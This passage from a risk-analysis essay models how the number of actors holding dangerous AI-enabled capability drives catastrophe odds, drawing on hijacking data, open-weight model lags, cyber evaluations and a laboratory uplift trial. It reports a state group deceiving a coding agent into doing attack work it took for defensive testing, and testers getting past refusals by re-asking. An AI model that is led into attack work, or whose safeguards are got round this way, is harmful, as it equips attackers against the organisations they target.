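The medians of 390 and 39 years assume that N stays at 179,765, but the worry about AI is that N will rise. A single jump is easy to deal with, since a tenfold increase in N cuts the median wait to a tenth. Steady growth has a stronger effect than most people expect. If N starts at N₀ and doubles every D years, the expected number of catastrophes builds up faster and faster, and the median wait becomes:

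D × log₂(1 + 0.48/(N₀pD))

The next table starts from Sotos's 179,765 and gives the median wait for different rates of growth.

| Growth of N | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in 100 million | p = 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 years | 390 years | 3,900 years |
| Doubles every 20 years | 25 years | 77 years | 140 years |
| Doubles every 10 years | 19 years | 48 years | 81 years |
| Doubles every 5 years | 13 years | 29 years | 45 years |

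If N stays constant, two people who disagree about p by a factor of ten also disagree about the median by a factor of ten. If N doubles every ten years, their medians differ by only about 30 years, because roughly three more doublings make up for a p that is ten times smaller. This helps the argument a good deal, because p is the least certain number in it.

But the table holds only if the growth continues. With a p of one in a billion and a doubling every ten years, there would be about 48 million holders by the median date. That is possible, but a capability to end civilization would then be about as common as a university degree in a large country. Growth also has to stop eventually, if only because the number of people is limited.

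### What "approaches one" requires

People who make this argument often conclude that the chance of catastrophe "approaches one" over time. This is correct for any constant hazard rate, however small, since e^(−Npt) shrinks towards zero as t grows. If asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs kept arriving at the same rate for ever, another would almost certainly hit the Earth, but few people treat this as a reason for drastic action this century. The hazard rate and the period of interest are more informative than the eventual outcome. A proponent who can defend a hazard rate of 1 percent per year doesn't need to assume an unlimited future, since that rate gives a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within a century.

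The conclusion also depends on how the hazard rate changes over time. The chance of no catastrophe is about e^(−H), where H is the sum of the yearly rates so far. The chance of catastrophe approaches one only if H grows without limit. H will do so if the rate always stays above some fixed positive level, however low. If the rate falls towards zero, whether H grows without limit depends on how quickly the rate falls.

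Here are three cases that all start at 1 percent per year.

| Hazard rate | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 39% | 63% | 99% | Approaches 100% |
| Falls slowly: 1% × 50/(50 + t) | 29% | 42% | 70% | Approaches 100% |
| Falls by 2% of itself each year | 27% | 35% | 39% | 39% |

In the last case the yearly rates add up to 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, over the whole future. That is as much risk as 50 years at the starting rate, so the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is below 50 percent. In the middle case the hazard rate also falls towards zero, but too slowly for the sum to be finite, so the chance of a catastrophe still approaches 100 percent. It rises slowly, reaching 50 percent after 150 years and about 93 percent after 10,000 years.

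A fall of 2 percent a year is modest, since it takes about 34 years to halve the hazard rate. But if the number of holders, N, doubles every ten years, p has to halve about every eight years for the hazard rate to fall that fast. N may not come down once it has risen, because knowledge is hard to take back. Since p is the chance that a holder actually causes a catastrophe, it falls whenever better vaccines, detection or policing make an attempt less likely to succeed. The formula does not determine whether p will fall faster than N grows.

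Sotos's argument depends on the hazard staying high for far longer than a century. He calculates that after 80 times the median survival time, only one civilization in 10^24 would be left, since half of the remaining civilizations disappear in each median period. He considers this severe enough to be the "Great Filter", Robin Hanson's name for whatever stops lifeless matter from turning into civilizations that spread visibly across space. With a median of 390 years, 80 periods are about 31,000 years, a very short time in a galaxy billions of years old.

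But this requires the hazard to stay the same for all 31,000 years in every civilization. If it started at the same level and fell by 2 percent a year, 91 percent of civilizations would survive indefinitely. Even with a median of 39 years and the same rate of decline, about 41 percent would, which is too many for the hazard to explain why we see no other civilizations. Civilizations that had lasted thousands of years would also tend to be those that had found a way to reduce the hazard, so a constant rate is least believable for the survivors, who matter most to the calculation. Spreading to other planets could be one such way, because a single release would no longer reach everybody. Sotos assumes that advanced biotechnology always arrives before a civilization can do this.

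## Unequal holders, common causes and unknown probabilities

The formula (1 − p)^(Nt) assumes identical, independent holders and a known p. Real holders differ, depend on the same software and hear about each other's attacks, and nobody has measured p. Correcting for these facts can raise or lower the estimated risk. The largest correction comes from uncertainty about p, and it can change the estimate from a probable catastrophe to an unlikely one.

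### Some holders are far more dangerous than others

If each holder has its own yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a safe year is the product of all the (1 − p) terms. For small chances, this is about e^(−S), where S is the sum of the chances. S replaces Np as the hazard rate, and how S is divided among the holders makes almost no difference.

For example, if ten holders each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within the year and a million others have no chance, S is 0.1 and the chance of a catastrophe that year is 9.6 percent. If instead a million holders each have a one-in-10-million chance, S is still 0.1 and the chance of a catastrophe is 9.5 percent.

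Violent crime is very unevenly distributed. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) covers 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. About 1 percent of them had three or more convictions for violent crime, and this group accounted for 63 percent of all such convictions, roughly 170 times as many per person as the rest of the population. Part of this gap exists because the researchers selected the group by its convictions. It is unknown whether catastrophic misuse would be as concentrated, but it is hard to think of a reason why it would be spread evenly.

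If the risk is concentrated in ten of a million holders, checking a sample would be misleading. Someone who vetted 10,000 holders at random would have a 90 percent chance of finding none of the ten. Cutting the number of holders by nine-tenths would not reduce the risk if those who gave up the capability were all harmless.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos says that any spread of p around its average shortens a civilization's survival, so his short survival times are a best case. This is correct for differences between holders, because the product of their chances of not acting is largest, for a fixed sum, when those chances are equal. But the effect is tiny while the individual chances of acting are small, as the difference between 9.6 and 9.5 percent shows. It becomes noticeable only when one holder is very likely to act. One holder with a 50 percent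 chance of acting gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, while fifty holders at 1 percent each give 39 percent.

Sotos illustrates his remark with one person who acquires the technology in order to end civilization and so has a p of 1, which reduces survival time to zero. But among his 179,765 holders, one such person raises the average p from one in 100 million to about one in 180,000. If every holder had that average p, the median wait for a catastrophe would be only eight months. Almost all of the drop in survival time therefore comes from the higher average, and very little from the differences between holders.

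### Holders who act together

If a hundred holders each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent. If they all act or all refrain together, it is 1 percent. The expected number of catastrophic acts is one in both cases, but when the holders are linked, there is a 1 percent chance of a hundred acts at once. Dependence could also raise the chance of at least one catastrophe to 100 percent, if the holders somehow took turns so that exactly one acted each year. With the same number of holders and the same individual probabilities, the chance can therefore be anywhere between 1 and 100 percent.

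Most real cases would be mixed. The next table assumes that part of each holder's 1 percent chance comes from a common cause that makes all of them act, such as a faulty update to shared software, and that the rest is independent.

| Share of the risk from the common cause | At least one of 100 acts | All 100 act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Effectively 0% |
| Half | 40% | 0.5% |
| Nine-tenths | 10% | 0.9% |
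| All | 1% | 1% |

When there are many holders, even a little independence among them makes at least one act much more likely. If the number of holders rises from 100 to 1,000, the chance of at least one act rises from 10 percent to 64 percent in the nine-tenths case, but stays at 1 percent in the fully linked case. Anyone who objects that holders are linked therefore has to show that they are linked almost completely.

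Linking the holders also does harm when a catastrophe needs many acts. Suppose 2,000 people have easy nuclear bombs that each kill a million, and each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of using theirs in a given year. If they acted independently, they would destroy about two cities a year and take about 600 years to reach Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. If instead a common cause moved all of them at once in about one year in a thousand, they would pass the threshold in a day. The average number of deaths per year is the same in both cases. Where one release of a pathogen is enough, however, linking the holders lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

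Many holders would rely on the same few AI models, which could give their failures a common cause. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a small number of models, mostly from the US and China, now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. Models from different developers may also share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one may depend on the same institutions and infrastructure, so a single failure could weaken both.

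The best evidence on AI systems failing at the same time comes from finance. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that when language-model agents in financial markets had to work with adversarial information, the market's errors were five to seven times as large as in a baseline with only random noise, because the agents failed together. Choosing models from more providers does not remove the main cause, which is the models' shared assumptions. Adding more agents does not remove it either, because shared errors do not cancel out in a large population as independent errors do. Bad trades are very different from attacks, but the result is a reason to doubt that having many AI suppliers makes holders independent.

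Common causes have already appeared in hacking. *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (LB.ua, 2026) reports that several European governments took websites offline on 21 October 2026 after researchers used AI to find hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language. It also relays a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and security companies, most of which had seen attacks rise by 30 to 100 percent in October. Specialists blamed autonomous AI tools that had become openly available, so one release can equip many attackers in the same month. The Israeli firm Sygnia said that on 29 October alone it turned away as many victims as in the first half of the year, because its teams had no capacity left. If the same number of attacks had been spread over a year, defenders would have had time to help.

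Other firms in the survey saw less of this. Rapid7 recorded 41 percent more attacks but no more critical incidents than before, and Sophos and Huntress had no more cases than a year earlier. Common causes can also arise among developers. Mondaq's *The Attacker Is The AI Now* links a single testing contractor to incidents at four AI companies.

### Nobody knows p

Every calculation so far has used a definite value of p. Someone who is unsure of p can get a badly wrong answer by averaging the values they consider possible and putting that average into the formula.

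A million holders over 100 years make 100 million holder-years. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99 percent chance that p is one in 10 billion per holder-year and a 1 percent chance that it is one in a million. The average p is about one in 100 million, almost entirely because of the higher value. If p equals that average, the expected number of catastrophes is about one, and the formula gives a 64 percent chance of at least one.

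But the person believes p is one of two other numbers, not one in 100 million, so they should work out the chance of a catastrophe for each and take the weighted average. If p is one in a million, the expected number of catastrophes is 100 and at least one is practically certain, which contributes 1 percent. If p is one in 10 billion, the chance is about 1 percent, which contributes nearly another 1 percent. The total is about 2 percent rather than 64 percent.

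The two methods give the same expected number of catastrophes but different chances of at least one, because a chance cannot exceed 100 percent. In the bad case 100 catastrophes are expected, but one is enough, and the other 99 raise the average p without making a catastrophe any more likely. The chance of survival is a convex function of p (its curve bends upwards), so the average chance of survival across the possible values of p is always at least the chance of survival at the average p (Jensen's inequality).

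| Period | Chance using the average p | Average of the two chances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 1.1% |
| 100 years | 64% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 years | Nearly 100% | 10% |

Over one year the shortcut causes little error. The error increases as N or t grows, and the argument about many holders relies mainly on cases where N or t is large.

Sotos's remark is therefore backwards when the spread in p represents uncertainty or differences between civilizations. His reason is that survival is (1 − p) raised to a positive power. But a power greater than one makes the curve convex, so spread lengthens survival. In the example above, it raises the chance of surviving the century from 36 to 98 percent.

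This also weakens his explanation of why the galaxy seems empty. Suppose p is one in 100 million in 99 percent of civilizations and a thousand times lower in the rest. After 80 median lifetimes, about 31,000 years, nearly 1 percent of civilizations would survive, compared with the one in 10^24 that Sotos calculates. That is far too many to explain the apparent emptiness. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that even if 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves, this would do little to resolve the paradox.

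Their paper is about the same mistake in estimating the chance that a civilization arises at a given star. In its example, that chance is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the probability of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10^−44. When they drew the factors at random from that range, 21 percent of the simulated galaxies were empty. The midpoint calculation was wrong by 42 orders of magnitude because it ignored the uncertainty in the factors.

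Uncertainty can also raise an estimate. Someone sure that p is one in 10 billion would put the risk over the century at 1 percent, and admitting a 1 percent chance of the much higher value doubles it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the general point that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Suppose a careful analysis puts the risk at one in 10,000 but has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the risk is 5 percent. The total is then about 0.26 percent, 26 times the calculated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so very low estimates deserve as much suspicion as very high ones.

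If p is unknown, years without a catastrophe are evidence that it is low. In the example, one such year with a million holders would cut the credence in the high value from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent, and ten such years would cut it to about one in two million. The record so far is only weak evidence that p is low, because there have never been a million holders. It would also be weak evidence about newcomers who were more dangerous than the earlier holders.

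### The world reacts

Sotos states that his model ignores the effects of near misses. Reactions to a warning, meaning an attack or near miss that falls well short of a catastrophe, can change the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. Reactions to the first catastrophe come too late to change that chance, although they may prevent a second. Suppose warnings come at an average rate of 10 percent a year and catastrophes at 0.5 percent.

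| Effect of the first warning on the hazard rate | Chance of a catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Doubles it | 61% |
| None | 39% |
| Cuts it by nine-tenths | 9% |
| Cuts it to zero | 5% |

The remaining 5 percent is the chance that the catastrophe comes before any warning. It would be much higher if small attacks did not outnumber catastrophic ones by so much.

Aircraft hijacking is a well-documented case of both clamping down and imitation. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes counts eight hijackings of American airliners from 1961 to 1967 and 124 from 1968 to 1972. From 5 January 1973 airlines had to search all passengers and their hand luggage. There was one hijacking that year and ten in the next three years.

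The clampdown probably caused most of the fall in American hijackings, although hijacking also declined abroad and may have been a fad that would have passed anyway. Landes tested this by using the number of foreign hijackings as a measure of the fad. He estimated that halving that number in the peak years would have cut American hijackings by 15 to 19 percent, while catching 80 percent of hijackers in those years, rather than the actual average of 45 percent, would have cut them by 55 to 63 percent. The United States and Cuba also agreed in February 1973 to extradite or punish hijackers, so screening was not the only change. The clampdown came only after more than 130 hijackings. Waiting for that many attempts to cause an engineered pandemic would be too dangerous if even one in a hundred became a catastrophe.

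The effect of deterrence also depends on whom it deters. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) examined 1,101 hijacking attempts worldwide between 1931 and 2003. The countermeasures it studied significantly reduced attempts by ordinary hijackers but not by terrorists. If most of the sum S comes from a few determined people, a clampdown that deters everybody else leaves S nearly unchanged.

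Dugan and colleagues also found that hijackings increased after a run of successful ones, but not after failures. They cite Holden (1986), who estimated that each successful American hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful hijacking for ransom to two. If each attack leads to r more, and each of those does the same, the total number of attacks, including the first, is 1/(1 − r) as long as r is below one. When r is 0.75 the total is four, and when r is two it grows without limit. The ransom wave ended because the imitators failed. Landes records that after a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in 1971, seventeen others tried to copy him and none got away with it. Imitators might succeed more often if they could download the same AI tool that had worked for the first attacker.

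These findings may not apply to suicidal attackers. The official definition of a successful hijacking requires the hijackers to escape immediate death or arrest, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 count as failures.

Mass shootings are closer in motive, but the size of the contagion effect is disputed. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, analysed 176 American mass killings with firearms and estimated that each one incites an average of 0.30 more (plausible range 0.12 to 0.56), mostly within about two weeks. They found no significant effect for shootings that killed three people or fewer, perhaps because those get less attention. Lankford and Tomek (2017) argued that the timing of the killings fits a model without contagion, but *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings* reports that a contagion model fits the same data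 better, because killings cluster within days of each other.

Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, made no assumption about how quickly a shooting's influence on later ones fades. They attributed between 46 and 90 percent of shootings to earlier ones, depending on the data set. These figures seem too high, because the method assumes a constant underlying rate, so a general rise in shootings over the years could look like imitation.

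Governments have reacted to AI before any catastrophe. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, apparently after learning of a way around one model's safeguards (Regan 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*). But the response to a summer of incidents with AI agents was weaker. The American accord was voluntary and came with no new federal rules, while Australia planned a law requiring companies to report such incidents (ASPI 2026, *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports*).

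### An upper limit on the total

Let H be the expected number of catastrophes over the whole period, added up over all holders and including any effect of warnings. The chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed H, however unequal the holders are and however they are linked. It can't exceed 1 either. So for any small number h:

Chance of a catastrophe ≤ (credence that H is greater than h) + h

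With a million holders over a century and an h of 0.01, H can exceed h only if the average p is above one in 10 billion. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the average p is that high can't consistently put the total risk above 2 percent. The more holders there are, the lower the average p must be to count as negligible. With 100 million holders, it would have to be below one in a trillion.

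This limit doesn't help a sceptic who can't defend the low credence. Being 99 percent sure that H is below 0.01 means being 99 percent sure that a million people with the power to devastate civilization would do so less than once in 10,000 years on average. A less confident person might give 30 percent credence to p being at least one in 100 million. If the holders are independent, that means 30 percent credence that H is at least one, and a total risk of at least 19 percent.

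Anyone who claims that catastrophe is nearly certain has to be nearly certain that p is above zero. Adding holders raises the estimate only by making lower values of p matter, and it does nothing in the cases where p is zero. Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that no small group will ever be able to kill a billion people, even with the best AI, can put the risk of small groups causing that many deaths at no more than 60 percent, whatever N is.

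## How many actors come to hold dangerous AI capability

Nobody knows how many actors hold dangerous AI capability (N), but it is far fewer than the number of people who use AI. AI can raise N because capable models can reach more people and because better models can take each person further towards completing a destructive act. Researchers have measured the spread of models fairly well. There is much less evidence on how much a model helps somebody with physical work, and the best of it comes from a single laboratory trial.

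### How a capability spreads

At first, only the developer and a few chosen partners have a new capability. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and writes working attacks on them, to 13 large American firms, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. A developer that releases a model this way knows every organisation that has it.

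When a developer offers a model as a public service, millions of people can send it requests, and its safeguards sometimes fail to catch the dangerous ones. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had convinced Anthropic's coding agent that the work it was doing was defensive security testing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in attacks on about thirty organisations, a small number of which succeeded. State hackers could already break into networks, so the model let this group do more but probably did not create a new actor with dangerous capability. Anthropic could detect the campaign because it ran the model as its own service.

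A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control. Attackers may not need to remove the safeguards. In UK AISI's tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. AlgeriaTech reports that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or biology tasks that the organisation SaferAI set.

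Some models with published weights are too large for most people to run on their own computers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, while a good consumer graphics card holds a few tens of gigabytes. Most people would have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model. But smaller models are improving too. In August 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from at most a year earlier (*Open-weight models*).

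A model can go from restricted to open quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai gave its new model, GLM-5.3, only to selected security partners. By 16 October, Epoch ranked it the best open-weight model at hacking. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 on the day of its launch, so this caution was new, but it delayed wide access to GLM-5.3 by about two months at most.

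Theft or a leak can spread a model that was never offered as a public service. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. How much a theft raises N depends on what the thief does next. A government that steals a model and keeps it was probably a holder already, so N would not change, but a thief who posts the file raises N as much as a developer publishing it would, with no lag.

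Restrictions can also increase demand for open models. When the American government limited foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading developer to keep open-weight models as a hedge against such cutoffs.

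### How far open models trail

The *lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives Epoch's 2024 estimate that open-weight models lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. By October 2025 Epoch's estimate was about three months, after the lag had shrunk a great deal and then grown slightly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 2026) calculated that the open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo were 93 and 177 days behind.

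These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A likely reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. But people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and if those companies run the models badly, the lag looks longer than it is.

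In hacking, UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months behind the best models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best models from February on short tasks that each test a specific skill. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it only matched a model from November 2025. UK AISI gives less weight to the network result because it ran fewer of those tests.

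Barry's newer estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is slightly longer and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. The lag may have grown, but the estimates use different tests, so they don't prove it. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so Barry's estimate puts it level with closed models from early 2026, before those jumps.

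The lag limits the *adaptation buffer*, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. A buffer only postpones the increase in N. Suppose publishing a model raises the hazard rate from 0.1 to 1 percent a year. A six-month lag then gives a one-time reduction of 0.0045 in the expected number of catastrophes. It does more good only if defenders use those months to lower the later hazard, for example by fixing flaws found with the closed model.

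### What Kimi K3 could do

Average lags can hide large differences on the hardest tasks. Kimi K3 is a good example because two governments tested it together. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their results a week after Moonshot released the model and shortly before the company was due to publish the weights.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites into attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports scores of 32 percent for Kimi K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best closed models achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target, for 20 of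 the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it for none. So an attacker who needed that result would have gained nothing from Kimi K3 on these flaws, although its score was more than 40 percent of the leaders' average.

In the other test, each model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most capable closed models finished it in six and seven of ten. The testers had given the models a way into the network, which had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders.

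Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do. An ordinary customer of an American company would have got less help than the testers did. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence. A licence is unlikely to deter an attacker. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open models even though Meta's licence forbade it.

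Three months after the assessment, GLM-5.3 passed a more practical test. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and the fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to make and required one click from the victim.

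### The falling price of the same capability

UK AISI also compared the prices of pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The price of roughly the same capability therefore fell by a factor of 2.5 in four months in one comparison and 45 in five months in the other. These are advertised prices, which can differ from the true cost of running a model. Epoch found a similarly wide range in March 2025, when it estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task.

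More recent tests by the company Vals support the same conclusion. In simulated break-ins, a restricted OpenAI model reached about 81 percent of its objectives and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download reached 73 percent, according to Mediafax. Each attempt cost $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model and $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model. The gap in performance was wider in the harder scenario, which involved getting from one company's network into another's. There, the OpenAI model reached 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model reached 21.

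Lower prices probably add few actors with dangerous hacking capability, because the price was already low. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of a full attempt at about £65 in March 2026, which almost anyone can afford. Lower prices do allow more attempts. If nobody is watching the network, a model that succeeds once in ten tries is as useful as one that always succeeds but costs ten times as much per try. On a defended network, the failed attempts may alert somebody.

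Training has also become cheaper, so more organisations can build a capable model and decide for themselves whether to publish it. By Epoch's estimates, Z.ai trained GLM-4.7 in 2025 with about a fifth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, yet GLM-4.7 scores about 19 points higher on Epoch's index. The saving comes partly from better methods and data, and later developers can also learn from the models that earlier ones paid for.

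### From having a model to being a holder

Someone who has a capable model still has to get through three more stages to become a holder:

1. **Having a model.** A free chatbot account is enough.
2. **Having a model that will help.** The person has to get around the safeguards or run an open-weight model without them.
3. **Having the skill and materials.** This includes a place to work, equipment, supplies, money, and the ability to do the physical work correctly.
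4. **Being able to deliver the harm.** The result has to reach its victims in a form that works, before the police or an accident stops the attack. Aum Shinrikyo had a laboratory and plenty of money, but the nerve gas it made was impure and its method of release was crude.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A model can supply much of the knowledge and some of the technical skill, but it cannot supply a laboratory or keep a group together for a year.

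The following calculation is illustrative. It starts from Bengio and colleagues' estimate that leading AI systems have 700 million weekly users, and all the shares are invented. Each share applies to the people who got through the previous stage. The calculation ignores what people want.

| Stage | Share who pass (invented) | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Have a model | Starting point | 700 million |
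| Have a model that will help | 1 in 100 | 7 million |
| Have the skill and materials | 1 in 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Can deliver the harm | 1 in 20 | 350 |

In this example, one user in two million is a holder. Small errors in the three shares multiply, so if all three are too low by a factor of three, there are 9,450 holders instead of 350, and if all three are too high by the same factor, there are 13. If p is one in a million per year, the median wait for a catastrophe would be about 73 years with 9,450 holders, 2,000 years with 350, and 53,000 years with 13.

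The table also can't be used to predict what happens when a barrier disappears. If everybody had a model that would help, the remaining shares would give 35,000 holders, a hundred times as many. But the people who can already get such a model are probably more skilled than the rest. If every person with the skill and materials already had a model willing to help, removing the safeguards on everybody else's models would add no holders. The real increase would be between zero and a hundredfold.

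In hacking, the stages are barely separate. The model does most of the skilled work, the materials are a computer and a few dollars, and delivery happens over the network. The number of capable attackers can therefore rise within months of a model's publication. Some people still fail because they cannot get into a network or because its defenders stop them, and a rise in capable attackers does not mean that any of them could cause a catastrophe.

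In biology, getting a model that will help seems to be a smaller obstacle than doing the physical work. Zhang reports that before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on laboratory troubleshooting and practical knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and other open models did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. If this kind of knowledge had been the main barrier, the number of people able to make a dangerous pathogen should have jumped in 2025.

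### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

*Uplift* is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The strongest direct evidence on uplift in biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together modelled the process of building a virus; 77 could use AI models and 76 had only the internet.

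Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core workflow (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, just short of statistical significance. When the tasks were pooled, people with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also probably got further through the intermediate steps.

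Nine of the 153 participants, or one in 17, completed the workflow. Few studies have measured how many people drop out at the skill stage, and this one used a model task rather than a weapon. A lone attacker would probably do worse, because the participants did not have to find a laboratory, obtain supplies or avoid the police. An attacker with helpers, more time and a stronger motive might do better.

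The trial could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Anthropic estimated in mid-2025, perhaps a doubling or tripling of the likelihood of success in several areas. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. For a tripling, the chance would have been about two in three. The estimate for a typical task is also compatible with a doubling, but not with a tripling.

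People who find the trial reassuring point out that written tests had suggested models would help much more than they did. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work, and beat its expert baseline on open-ended questions by up to 60 percent. Hong and colleagues conclude that good scores on biology tests had not led to comparable gains in the lab. If so, higher scores since the trial are weak evidence that today's models would help beginners more.

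The opposing argument is that the models tested are out of date. The best models of early summer 2025 score about 147 on Epoch's index, while GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores 158, and stronger models have followed. A null result with the older models does not rule out a large effect with the newer ones, and if we waited for proof of uplift, the models would have spread before we had it.

The disagreement depends largely on why the beginners failed. SecureBio and RAND found bad advice in transcripts from a 2025 trial, which better models could fix. But if the beginners lacked the hands-on skill to follow good advice, better models would help much less, at least until AI can watch people work and correct them. Repeating the experiment with current models would do much to settle this, but nobody appears to have published such a trial.

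The trial also tested only beginners, and most new holders may not be beginners. Zhang reports that Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Trained people start much closer to being able to carry out an attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300,000 people have scientific training that falls just short of what an attack requires, and that AI makes up the difference for 1 percent of them. That adds 3,000 holders, as many as if AI had given the capability to one in every 233,000 of its 700 million users. A trial with 153 beginners could not detect an effect that rare.

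## How many holders would want to use it

A trained scientist who becomes a holder through AI adds to the hazard rate only if that person might cause a catastrophe, deliberately or by accident. The deliberate part of p depends on how many holders want to kill on a huge scale, how often those holders try, and how often they succeed. Few people have ever tried, so the debate is mostly about how to interpret a handful of cases and many years in which nothing happened.

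### Skill and the wish to kill

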